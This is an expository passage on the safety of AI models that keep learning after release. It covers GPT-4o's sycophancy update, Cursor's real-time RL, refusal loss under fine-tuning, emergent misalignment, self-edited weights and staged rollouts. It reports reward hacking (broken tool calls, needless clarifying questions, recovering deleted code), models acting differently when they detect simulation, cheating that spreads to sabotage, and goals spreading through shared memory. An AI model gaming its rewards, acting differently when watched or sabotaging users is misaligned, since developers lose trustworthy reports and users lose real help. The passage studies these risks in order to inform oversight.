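The GPT-4o case can also be read as reassuring. OpenAI's normal process detected a bad update in three days and removed it about a day later. OpenAI had also made five major updates in about a year, each with its own tests, rather than changing the model continuously. The case therefore shows the danger of using ratings as a reward more than any danger of frequent updates.

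Discrete releases made the fault easier to find. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and all of them received the new personality within two days, so the change was obvious to anyone who used it often. If the same shift had been spread over 60 daily updates, no single day would have stood out. Each version might also have won an A/B test against the one before, because users liked the flattery. Comparing the model with a much older checkpoint can expose gradual poisoning, but it would help here only if the test didn't depend on user ratings. Developers could test whether both versions correct a fixed set of false claims.

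The quick reversal removed only the most extreme version, HH. GG remained the default until August, when OpenAI released the less validating GPT-5. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't establish what caused the crises, and at least one user's conversations about suicide began in March, before HH existed.

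Harm to a small minority is also hard to see in an average. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. An A/B test with 10,000 users would include about seven such people. Even if the new model were dangerous for all seven, the average rating would hardly change.

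## Cursor's coding agent, updated from user behaviour every few hours

Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, can release new versions of its own models several times a day, each trained on how programmers reacted to the one before. By comparison, OpenAI made about five major updates to GPT-4o in a year. Cursor's coding agent, Composer, edits files and runs commands, so it is much more like the general agents that developers want to keep training than an ad model is. Nearly all the public evidence about how the system works comes from Cursor itself.

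### Learning when to suggest nothing

Cursor first used the method on Tab, a small model that predicts a programmer's next change. After each keystroke or cursor movement, Tab may show a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

A wrong suggestion is distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, appears to have used a separate small model for this, which hid any suggestion scoring below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself with reinforcement learning. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average:

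$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and whether it leads to further suggestions.

Jain reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If users had accepted 300 of the old model's 1,000 suggestions, they would accept about 303 of the new model's 790. They would get about as much help and see about 210 fewer unwanted suggestions.

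### Why the data must come from the current model

Tab's update rule is a policy gradient, which in compact form is:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\right]$$

Here s is the state of the programmer's code, a is the model's action, π is the probability the model gives to that action, and R is the reward. J is the average reward, and ∇ is the direction in which to move the weights to raise a quantity fastest. The rule makes actions with a positive reward more likely and those with a negative reward less likely.

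E is an average over the current model's actions, but after an update, the log contains only the previous model's actions. Training is called on-policy when the data come from the version of the model that it is about to change.

Suppose that in a certain situation Tab suggests renaming a variable half the time. Programmers usually reject the suggestion, and an update cuts the share to 5%. Renaming still makes up half the examples in the old log, so training on that log again would keep discouraging a suggestion Tab now rarely makes. The log would also have few examples of what Tab now suggests instead.

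Engineers can reweight old examples, much as recommender systems correct for their own choices, but reweighting becomes unreliable when the new model often does something the old one rarely did.

Ad models can use old data more easily than Tab can. They estimate how likely people are to click an ad, and last week's clicks are still evidence about that even if an older model chose the ads. Tab learns which of its own actions to repeat, so it needs data on how users react to its current behaviour. In 2025 Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a Tab checkpoint and collect the data for the next update.

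### Five hours from reaction to release

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar process, which it calls real-time reinforcement learning, for Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that each cycle takes about five hours. The editor records how programmers respond to the current checkpoint. Cursor gathers billions of tokens from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards. The training program then adjusts all the model's weights and saves a new checkpoint. Cursor runs this checkpoint through its test suites and, if nothing has become significantly worse, releases it to people using Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for them.

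Google could test its ad model on each new click before training on that click (progressive validation). Cursor can't do the same with its logs, because a programmer's reaction applies to the old checkpoint's edit, and the new checkpoint would probably write something different. Cursor therefore needs separate tests, including CursorBench.

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that CursorBench uses tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's engineers. The median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with seven to ten in two public benchmarks, and the median request is only 390 characters. Other tests check whether the model edits code when the user only asked a question, and how it handles an interruption.

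A gradual change could still go undetected. If each update made Composer 1% less likely to edit a file, updating every five hours would reduce the editing rate by 28% in a week. Jackson and colleagues don't mention a canary stage or report how often a checkpoint fails its tests.

Composer learns most of its skills before real-time training begins. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, then trained it on more code and on simulated programming tasks. Federico Cassano, who led the research, explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that real-time training can't create a good model from scratch, because people won't use a bad model and so it never gets the feedback that would improve it.

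Real-time training is also less efficient than training in simulation. In a simulation, the model can try the same task 16 or 128 times, and the trainer can compare the attempts. With a real user, the model gets only one attempt, so if it fails, the trainer can't easily tell whether the request was hard or the answer was poor. Cursor needs very large batches to average out this noise. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which runs part of Cursor's infrastructure, called real-time training the "cherry on top".

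### Small gains, measured by Cursor

Cursor A/B tested the method on Composer 1.5. It reports that the agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency fell by 10.3%. It did not publish sample sizes, margins of error or the length of the test.

Cursor's test, like OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o, measured the kinds of user reaction that the company can also turn into rewards. The lower latency is also ambiguous, because a model that attempts less finishes sooner.

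The gains from real-time training are modest, even at face value. Composer 2, which had more training on code and simulated tasks, scored 61.3% on CursorBench, against 44.2% for Composer 1.5. CursorBench scores can't be compared exactly with the measures used for real-time training, but the results fit Dzhulgakov's description of real-time training as a finishing touch.

### Broken tool calls and needless questions

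Reward hacking means earning a high training reward in a way the designers did not intend. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from Composer's real-time training.

The first involved tool calls, the structured commands that Composer writes to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Suppose Composer succeeds at a type of task one time in five, and earns +1 for each success and −1 for each failure. A genuine attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while an invalid call earns nothing because the example is discarded.

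Each penalty makes genuine attempts at such tasks less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to one, other actions become more likely, including broken calls. Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks where it would probably fail. Jackson and colleagues describe this as deliberate, but these changes in probability would produce the same habit without any intention. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls in the data as failures.

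The delivery app's log was also missing some orders, but its model did not benefit from their absence, whereas training rewarded Composer for creating the gap in its own log.

The second case involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Suppose an edit that the user keeps earns +1, one that the user reverts earns −1, and a question earns zero. With a probability p that the user keeps the edit, editing earns on average:

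$$p-(1-p)=2p-1$$

An edit with a 45% chance of success earns −0.1 on average, so asking a question is the better choice even if the request was clear.

This can make the figures look better while the agent does less. Say Composer receives 100 requests, with a 70% chance of success on 60 of them and a 45% chance on the other 40.

| | Edits every time | Asks about the harder 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 20 | 24 |
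| Edits that users keep | 60 | 42 |
| Share of edits that users keep | 60% | 70% |

The reward and the share of edits kept both rise, although users get 18 fewer useful edits. Jackson and colleagues report how often edits persisted in Cursor's A/B test, but don't specify whether they counted per edit or per request. If they counted per edit, needless questions could have improved the result.

In this simplified example, the editing rate stops falling once Composer edits only the 60 easier requests. In Cursor's system, a quirk in the reward meant the incentive never reversed, and the editing rate would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, but did not publish the new formula.

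One possible fix is to subtract 0.2 from the reward for each question. Editing would then be the better choice whenever its chance of success was above 40%. But if the penalty were too large, Composer would start editing when it should ask. Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, but its engineers chose the 25% threshold on purpose.

Simulated training needs similar repairs. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes the model starting to write long passages of reasoning in code comments or to use no tool except the terminal. Engineers watch for such habits and sometimes add rewards to discourage them. Each new reward also gives the model another rule it may learn to exploit.

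### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that real-time training gives a model more opportunities to cheat, because it can exploit faults anywhere between the editor and the reward calculation. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with, since real users want working code and each attempted hack therefore "essentially becomes a bug report". In a simulation, a model that cheats simply gets a higher score.

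Some hacks do depend on the simulation. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks that remove a feature from a program and ask the model to rebuild it. In one, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the deleted code. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a programming interface. When a customer asks for a new feature, there is no deleted code for the model to recover. Cassano also told Sequoia Capital that a model can sometimes tell when it is in a simulated environment and behaves differently there.

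The two real-time cases are weaker evidence. Cursor found the decline in editing through its own monitoring, and Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered the broken tool calls, so neither is a documented case of users catching a cheat. Both hacks also changed something easy to count. Cursor also caught the Composer 2.5 hacks with monitoring tools during simulated training, so simulated training can expose cheating too.

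Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. Reward hacking happens because the reward doesn't truly capture what users want.

Like the people who rated ChatGPT's answers, programmers react only to what they notice. If a program crashes on certain inputs, a proper repair might be long and complicated, and programmers might keep it 80% of the time. A short patch that hides the error looks neater, so they might keep it 90% of the time. With the same +1 and −1 as before, the repair earns 0.6 on average and the patch earns 0.8, so training favours the patch. Users will also complain less, at least until someone finds the data corrupted by the hidden error. Williams and colleagues saw this happen with simulated users who couldn't see a booking error. The damage may also spread to other tasks, because learning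 to cheat has led some models to misbehave more widely.

Real users are therefore most useful for catching faults that soon inconvenience them. Developers still need tests that users' reactions can't influence, such as hidden checks on the finished program or reviews by security specialists of a random sample of accepted edits.

### From a click to advice that takes years

Composer's label arrives later and is less complete than a click, but is far better than the labels available for much other work. The table compares four kinds of outcome. The waits for the last two are examples, and the third column assumes the developer releases an update every five hours.

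| Outcome | Wait for the label | Updates released meanwhile | What the label can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click on an ad | Seconds or minutes | 0 | Whether the person was glad to have clicked |
| Edit that a programmer keeps | Within an hour | 0 | Bugs and security holes that surface later |
| Finished software project | Two weeks | 67 | Which of hundreds of steps helped |
| Career advice | Five years | About 8,800 | What would have happened otherwise |

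A finished project is in some ways a better label than a kept edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours between messages, which would make feedback rarer but "crisper", since users would judge a complete result. But the delay makes it harder to keep training data on-policy, meaning generated by the current model. When a two-week project finished, a developer that updates its model every five hours would be training on the actions of a model 67 versions old.

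Cassano expects Cursor to lengthen its cycle again as tasks get longer, which would also leave more time to test each update. A developer who wanted to keep the faster pace would need an earlier signal, such as whether the user seemed pleased with the first draft. Training on that signal would bring back the problem with ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings.

The same conflict affects defences against poisoning, since holding sessions back for two weeks also makes the data two weeks old. A developer who wants to quarantine sessions and still train on fresh data has to release updates less often.

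Longer tasks also make it harder to assign credit. If an agent makes 300 tool calls and earns one reward at the end, a single bad call has little influence on that reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of available tools. Cursor then trained the model to respond the same way without the hint. This helps with mistakes the developer can already recognise, but not with career advice whose quality nobody can yet judge.

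### Outside evidence

RLinf, an open-source project for reinforcement learning, tried to reproduce Tab's method. Its paper *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a modified code editor that recorded an acceptance when the user pressed the Tab key, and a rejection when ten seconds passed or the user made another edit. The team didn't have enough real users, so another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored the suggestions from 0 to 10 instead.

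After training on about 3,000 Python examples, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved its average score from 4.532 to 6.897, above the 6.545 scored by a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. But the same kind of AI judgment supplied both the training reward and the final score, so the model may have learned to produce output that DeepSeek-V3.1 rates highly. The experiment shows that the training method can raise a reward, but it doesn't test whether frequent updates from real users produce better code.

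Independent benchmarks suggest that Cursor can train a strong coding model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63 on the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index, behind GPT-5.5 at 65 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 67. In fast mode, it cost $0.44 per task, compared with $4.14 for Claude. However, Cursor's account of how it trained Composer 2.5 doesn't mention real-time training, so we can't tell from these scores how much users' reactions contributed.

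Trajectory and Fireworks AI help other companies retrain their models, but neither firm's claims amount to an independent test of Cursor's results.

### SpaceX's purchase and the claims about Grok

SpaceX, which also owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has since bought Cursor. SpaceX had highlighted Cursor's wide distribution to expert software engineers (Associated Press, *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion*, 2026). These engineers can buy other products, and their reactions are also unusually good training data because many of them can tell whether code works.

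The deal closed on 14 August 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The companies had already released their first joint model, Grok 4.5, in July. On 30 November, SpaceX renamed Cursor's editor Grok Build, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026) reports that the two companies' product and model teams now work together, and that an agent can continue a task in the cloud after the user closes the terminal. Jackson and colleagues expected feedback to become rarer for this kind of longer, less supervised work. It is undocumented whether Composer still updates every few hours under its new owner.

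Combining the companies also raises the question of who may train on customers' code. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that Cursor's engineers found a potential problem in the weeks before SpaceX introduced Grok Bot, a personal AI agent, in August. An investigation doesn't establish that any confidential data reached SpaceX. But a system that learns from use has to move records of customers' work into a training pipeline, and a company that buys the system may want to train other models on those records.

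Musk has made broader claims about Grok. When xAI released a beta of Grok 4.20 in February 2026, he asked the public for feedback, and The News International's *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4.2 public beta with rapid learning AI model* (2026) described a "rapid learning" design that would keep improving the model. xAI did not fully disclose how the design worked. At the launch of Grok 4.5, Asianet Newsable quoted Musk as promising that the Grok Build "harness" would become meaningfully more useful with that model each week. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and carries out its commands.

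Users could notice such improvements without any change to the model's weights. Engineers might have rewritten the instructions, fixed a tool or made the software faster. They might also have trained a new checkpoint on new simulated tasks, without user data. A product can also improve by using another company's model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* that SpaceX's agent was going to do this.

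Musk later conceded that Grok 4.7 had not reached the level of Claude Opus 5.5, according to Finance.ua's *Маск визнав, що Grok поступається моделям Anthropic*. Grok could still have improved every week, as claimed. To check the claim, outsiders would need to test dated checkpoints of Grok on the same tasks with the same harness, and SpaceX would need to disclose which checkpoints had been trained on users' reactions.

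## How a small weight update can change unrelated behaviour in a general model

If engineers train a click model on faulty data, it predicts clicks badly, but it can't start giving dangerous medical advice, because its only output is a probability. A general model's output isn't limited in this way, so its developers might train it only on customers' spreadsheets and later find that it has become more likely to write phishing emails when asked. Since the update was about spreadsheets, they may not have thought to test for that.

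### One set of weights for every skill

Google's ad model kept a separate weight for each feature, so a click on a hotel ad changed only the few hundred weights for the features involved. A language model uses many of the same weights for every prompt, whatever its subject.

The side effect of a small update can be estimated from gradients. A task's gradient lists how fast the model's error on that task would rise as each weight increases. An update for task A moves the weights against A's gradient, and the error on another task, B, then changes by roughly:

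$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta\,(g_A\cdot g_B)$$

Here L is the error, η is the step size, and the dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradient is (3, 1) for spreadsheets and (−1, 2) for refusing dangerous requests. Their product is −3 + 2 = −1, so a training step on spreadsheets with a step size of 0.1 raises the error on refusals by 0.1, even though the training data contained no dangerous requests. For two ads with no features in common, the product is zero. If the product is positive, training on one task improves the other.

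In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) show how heavily unrelated skills can rely on the same weights. In Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, they replaced eight rows of one matrix with random noise. This changed about 139,000 weights, or 0.0005% of the total. The model's accuracy fell from 58.5% to zero on maths problems and from 84.3% to 7.3% on six sets of image tasks. A repair based only on written maths problems then restored accuracy on the image tasks to 70.2%.

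The noise was 200 times the normal spread of the matrix's weights. With noise at 60 times the spread, the model did almost as well as before on a set of easy problems. Ordinary training makes much smaller changes to many more weights, so its side effects are usually less obvious.

### Refusals that fade during ordinary training

The best-studied side effect is the loss of refusals. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning a safety-trained model can make it more likely to help with harmful requests, even if the new data are harmless. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) builds on this finding and treats the loss as catastrophic forgetting, with refusing as the old task and the customer's work as the new one.

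They trained LLaMA2-7B, a small open model, on 10,000 safety examples. Half were harmful requests paired with refusals, and the rest were harmless requests that sounded suspicious, which helped keep the model from refusing too much. They then fine-tuned it as a customer might, on 5,000 maths problems, 5,000 sentences from film reviews or 10,000 programming tasks. To test it, they sent it harmful requests from three public collections, and another model judged whether its answers were safe.

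The model gave unsafe answers to 66.0% of the harmful requests after the maths training, 46.4% after the programming tasks and 6.2% after the film reviews. The film-review task requires only a verdict of positive or negative, which may be why it affected the model's other behaviour so little.

All of this fine-tuning used LoRA adapters, so maths training can weaken refusals even when each customer has a separate adapter.

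Several methods preserved the refusals much better. In Dark Experience Replay (DER), the developer saves a few hundred safety prompts, along with the scores that the safe model gave to each possible next token. Training then minimises:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert f(x)-z\rVert^2$$

The first term is the error on the customer's data. In the second, f(x) is the current model's scores on a saved prompt, z is the saved scores, and λ sets how much this term counts. If the model starts to answer the safety prompts differently, the second term grows, and training moves the model back toward its earlier answers. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) needs no saved prompts because it instead keeps the model's internal states on the customer's data close to those of the safe model.

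The table shows results for the maths task. The refusal figures come from runs in which Alssum and colleagues replaced 10% of the maths problems with harmful examples, and the maths scores come from runs without harmful examples.

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | DER | LwF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, no harmful examples | 66.0% | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| Unsafe answers, 10% harmful examples | 76.7% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
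| Unsafe answers, 20% harmful examples | 83.3% | 3.5% | 55.6% |
| Harmless but suspicious-sounding requests refused | 1.3% | 14.4% | 3.0% |
| Maths problems solved | 24.8% | 22.0% | 20.4% |

DER was the most robust, but it made the model refuse about one in seven harmless requests that sounded dangerous. It needed only 250 saved prompts here, and even with 50 it kept unsafe answers to 3.5% when a tenth of the data was harmful.

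A third method, A-GEM, uses the gradient product directly. Whenever an update would raise the error on the saved safety examples, A-GEM removes the part of the update responsible. In the two-weight example, it would change the spreadsheet gradient from (3, 1) to (2.8, 1.4), so that its product with the safety gradient is zero. A-GEM kept unsafe answers to 0.9% with clean maths data, but they rose to 16.6% when 10% of the examples were harmful. Harmful examples and refusals teach opposite answers to similar requests, and methods of this kind work poorly when the training examples conflict in this way.

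These results look much better than those of Williams and colleagues, whose chatbot kept learning to exploit vulnerable users despite added safety data. The difference is probably in what the training rewarded. Solving maths problems doesn't require a model to help criminals, so the loss of refusals was a side effect that a few safety examples could prevent. The chatbot scored higher when it gave harmful advice, and it did so in situations that standard safety data didn't cover.

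Saved examples therefore protect mainly the behaviours they represent. A developer who updates a general agent every few hours would need examples of everything the agent must keep doing. Alssum and colleagues also tested only one round of fine-tuning, on models with at most seven billion parameters, so it is unclear how well DER would work over hundreds of updates.

### A second safety patch weakens the first

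Updates intended to make a model safer can also interfere with each other. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) developed small patches that a company could send out between major releases. Each patch is a set of 50 learned vectors that software places in front of every prompt. The model's weights stay frozen, but the patch has about 200,000 trained numbers, and further training can erase the effects of earlier training on them.

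A first patch reduced Llama-2-7B's rate of toxic output from 100% to 43% on prompts chosen to elicit toxic text. Training the same patch to reduce gender bias as well raised the rate to 58%. Freezing the first patch and training a second one to work alongside it gave 83%. Averaging two separately trained patches gave 100%, the same as without a patch.

Mixing old toxicity examples into the bias training didn't lower the toxic rate, which was 58% with or without them. DER preserved refusals much better, perhaps because it also kept the model's scores close to their earlier values, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

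A patch trained only against bias also reduced the rate of toxic output to zero, but Arif and colleagues don't count this as a benefit because the quality of the text had deteriorated so sharply. An engineer who checked only the toxicity score would have missed the deterioration.

### Bad habits that spread

A model can also pick up behaviour that nobody trained it to show. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the best-known experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on coding conversations where the assistant's code contained security holes. Afterwards, the models also behaved in toxic and troubling ways when people asked them about other things. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model.

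Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as teaching material. So the insecure code alone wasn't enough. The effect seems to depend on an assistant giving someone insecure code without a good reason. One possible explanation is that a general tendency to act against the user makes all of the training examples more likely, so training strengthens that tendency, and it then appears in other conversations.

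An agent that learns from use could encounter such examples without anyone planning it. Cursor's Composer learned to emit broken tool calls because doing so improved its reward. Neither this habit nor its habit of asking needless questions is known to have changed its behaviour outside coding, but in at least one experiment, cheating spread beyond the tasks where it was learned.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported giving a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then training it in coding environments that Anthropic uses for its own models. The model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempted sabotage when working as a coding agent. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chats, but the problem persisted when it worked as an agent, so a developer who tested only chats would have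 missed it.

Three measures reduced the spread: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. With the third measure, the model still cheated but mostly didn't misbehave elsewhere, apparently because it no longer learned to associate cheating with breaking rules. It is less obvious how to use this measure with live customers, since the agent would be doing their work while being told that cheating is acceptable.

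### When the notes, tools or workflow change

An agent can change a great deal while its weights stay the same. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call it misevolution when an agent's self-improvement has undesirable or harmful results. They studied changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow separately.

Researchers tested models whose weights had been updated with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents coding tasks and learns by solving them. Every model became less safe, and the decline was gradual in two training runs that the researchers followed for 200 steps. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. A separate agent that learned to operate a computer refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before it trained on its own failures, but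 afterwards it carried out such instructions and clicked on the phishing sites.

Memory also had a large effect. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of software problems and wrote down strategies that had helped. Before it had these notes, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the notes in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent that the notes were "for reference only" raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

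Notes can also change behaviour suddenly. In a simulation, a customer service agent behaved consistently for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to associate refunds with high ratings. By round 60, its score on the safety tests had fallen sharply. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings caused a similar problem, but in the simulation a single conversation seems to have been enough. But an engineer who reads the notes can find that conversation and delete it.

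Changes to the workflow can be harder to spot. Shao and colleagues let software rearrange the steps of a coding agent to improve its test scores. The winning version generated three answers, then used another step to produce the final one. Although this looked harmless, the added step tended to favour more detailed answers, and for a harmful request the most detailed answer was often the most dangerous. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

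The evidence on tools is weaker. Agents built on eight different models first wrote a tool for a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive, and then received a similar job where security mattered. They handled the second job unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. The experiment had no comparison group of agents that did the second job without the first, so we can't tell how much of the unsafe behaviour came from reusing the tool. The agents also rarely noticed malicious code hidden in software from the internet. The best of six models refused it 7.28% of the time, and an instruction to check for safety raised this to 69.0%.

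Freezing an agent's weights therefore doesn't guarantee that it will keep refusing harmful requests. A developer who retests an agent only when its weights change would miss the effects of new notes and workflows, much as Cloudflare missed the danger in a file it refreshed every five minutes.

### A model that edits its own weights

In all these cases, a person or a training program determined how the weights changed. Fan and colleagues instead had Qwen3.5-27B determine the changes to its own weights. They gave it access to the weights, its graded answers to practice maths problems, and a limited number of test runs. It could write code that changed the weights directly, but software blocked it from computing gradients or doing any training.

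The model's main weakness was that it often kept reasoning, or repeated the same sentences, until it ran out of tokens. In one session it compared its internal states on 20 answers that had finished with those on 20 that hadn't, and found a direction that separated them. It then weakened that direction in two matrices of one early layer:

$$W \leftarrow W - 0.05\,uu^{\top}W$$

Here W is a matrix of weights and u is the direction, scaled to length one. If the matrix's output on some prompt had a component of 2.0 along u, the edit would reduce it to 1.9. The edit applies to every prompt, whether the prompt is about algebra or explosives. Accuracy on 490 new maths problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

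A second series of eight sessions produced larger gains. This time, software tested each proposed edit on 256 practice problems that the model couldn't see, and the model then chose whether to submit it. It withdrew in five sessions and submitted an edit in three. The best edit added 0.5 to a setting called the time-step bias in all 48 linear-attention layers. Accuracy rose 6.6 points to 63.8%. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, so the model improved partly by finishing more of them.

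Fan and colleagues emphasise that the accuracy of the model in use rose over these eight sessions and never fell. But every session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one, so the gains didn't build on each other. Three unrelated edits would also have a one in six chance of arriving in order from worst to best. The experiment shows that a model can find a useful change to its weights, but not that it can improve itself repeatedly.

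Smaller models from the same family did badly. The nine-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. It had tested its changes only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests couldn't detect losses on the problems it had been getting right. The four-billion-parameter model also made edits that broke it, but withdrew them at the end of the session.

The researchers tested the improved 27B model only on maths, so the edit's effect on refusals is unknown. Weakening a direction in this way resembles an earlier method by Arditi and colleagues, who found that refusals in language models depend on a single direction. If the direction for endless reasoning overlapped with the one for refusals, an edit that shortened the model's answers could also make it less likely to refuse. Fan and colleagues want every self-edited model to go through a safety evaluation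 and get a person's approval before anyone uses it.

### Could an agent's goals change in use?

Losing refusals is a change in behaviour, but *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in a 2026 series on continual learning for AI agents, argues that an agent's goals and values might also change after deployment. It describes three ways this could happen, and the evidence for them varies.

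The first is training on the job. Before release, a company can choose its training tasks carefully and remove those that encourage bad behaviour. After release, the tasks come from customers' work. The post compares this with employees who bill by the hour and become less honest about their time. This part of the argument has the most experimental support, because training on maths can weaken a model's refusals and training on insecure code can change its behaviour in unrelated conversations. Those experiments measured behaviour, though, and a model can behave worse without having acquired a lasting goal.

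The second is reflection. Richard Ngo calls it value systematisation when an agent comes to treat its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. A person might decide that all their ordinary moral views are really about maximising welfare, and then accept conclusions that would once have appalled them. An agent might notice that being helpful sometimes conflicts with being honest, and decide always to put one first. A chatbot without memory loses such a conclusion when the chat ends, but an agent that keeps learning could save it and act on it for months.

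The case for this second route is almost entirely theoretical, and according to the post itself, several researchers disagree with its account. Some reflection is still likely because developers want it. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will examine its core values and find that it genuinely endorses them.

The third is spread between copies. Many copies of an agent may share one memory or receive the same weight updates. If one copy developed the goal of influencing future copies, it would have a reason to write its goals into the shared memory, so goals of this kind might spread more easily than others. The existing evidence is indirect. Some chatbot personas have persuaded users to post prompts online that recreate the same persona in other people's chats. Spread through a shared memory would not depend on people passing on prompts.

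The three could also reinforce each other. An agent might pick up a bad habit from its work, turn it into a general principle by reflecting on it, and pass the principle on to other copies of itself.

Much of the hope in the post depends on updates being bounded and legible. An agent with bounded updates can't drift arbitrarily far from the checkpoint its developer tested, and people can read legible updates, such as plain-text notes. One disadvantage of text is that an agent could copy its notes and start new agents with them more easily than it could steal its weights.

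According to the post, companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the public any agents whose updates are both unbounded and unreadable. In one plausible scenario, they keep such agents mostly in-house and release tested snapshots, if neither competitors nor regulators push them to do otherwise, but the post leaves open how likely this is. Open-source developers will probably release unrestricted versions, though, and if these are much more capable, other companies may follow. The hardest research tasks may also require weight changes that no one can limit in advance.

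The size of a weight update is a poor guide to its effects. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, changing 0.0005% of the weights destroyed the model's ability to do maths. One self-edit added 3.0 to the time-step bias in seven layers and barely affected accuracy, while adding 0.5 in all 48 layers produced the largest gain. A certified limit on updates would therefore have to be defined by the model's behaviour.

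The other hope is to repeat character training, in which developers train a model before release to behave like an honest and helpful assistant. They could repeat a little of this training every day, before the updated model returns to users. Developers could also correct newly discovered faults quickly in an agent that keeps learning, though according to the post, methods that teach skills well may not teach values equally well.

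No one has tested daily character training on an agent that learns from real users, but the nearest evidence suggests that timing may matter. DER, which used safety examples during the new training, preserved nearly all of a model's refusals. Shao and colleagues applied safety training afterwards and recovered only about three percentage points. The comparison is only suggestive because the models and methods differed, but it favours including character training in every update over relying on later repairs.

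## Testing and undoing updates when the model takes actions

The developer of a general agent can't list in advance every behaviour that an update might have changed. Software companies have a milder version of this problem, because a change to one program can break others that depend on it. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of guidance on keeping large online services running, reports that new code and configuration changes trigger most of the company's incidents. Staged release and rollback limit the damage. They work well for web pages, because a user who gets a broken page can usually reload it later, but an agent can do permanent damage during the staged release.

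### From offline tests to rollback

Engineers first test an update offline. For example, they might have the updated coding agent work through 5,000 old requests, each in its own copy of a project. These tests catch only faults that show up in the stored tasks and that engineers thought to look for.

The next step is shadow running, in which the new version answers copies of live requests but users never see its answers. Facebook tested new abuse filters this way. Shadow running is harder when a request changes something outside the program. Google warns that artificial test traffic could make a billing system charge real customers. Agents make many such changes. If a shadow agent can't send an email, it never receives the reply and can't attempt the rest of the task. Developers can give it copied files and a simulated mail server, but the agent may behave differently there than in a customer's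 real systems.

In the canary stage, engineers compare the small share of traffic on the new version with the control, the traffic still on the old version. In Google's example, a faulty release fails 20% of the requests it handles. If it receives 5% of traffic, only 1% of all requests fail. An overall error rate of 1% can look like ordinary noise, so Google measures the two groups separately.

Google advises judging a canary by a few measurements, perhaps a dozen at most, that closely track problems users would notice. For a website, failed requests and slow responses work well. An agent that emails the wrong client produces no error message, so its developer needs other measurements, such as how often users undo its changes or how often it tries to open files outside the project.

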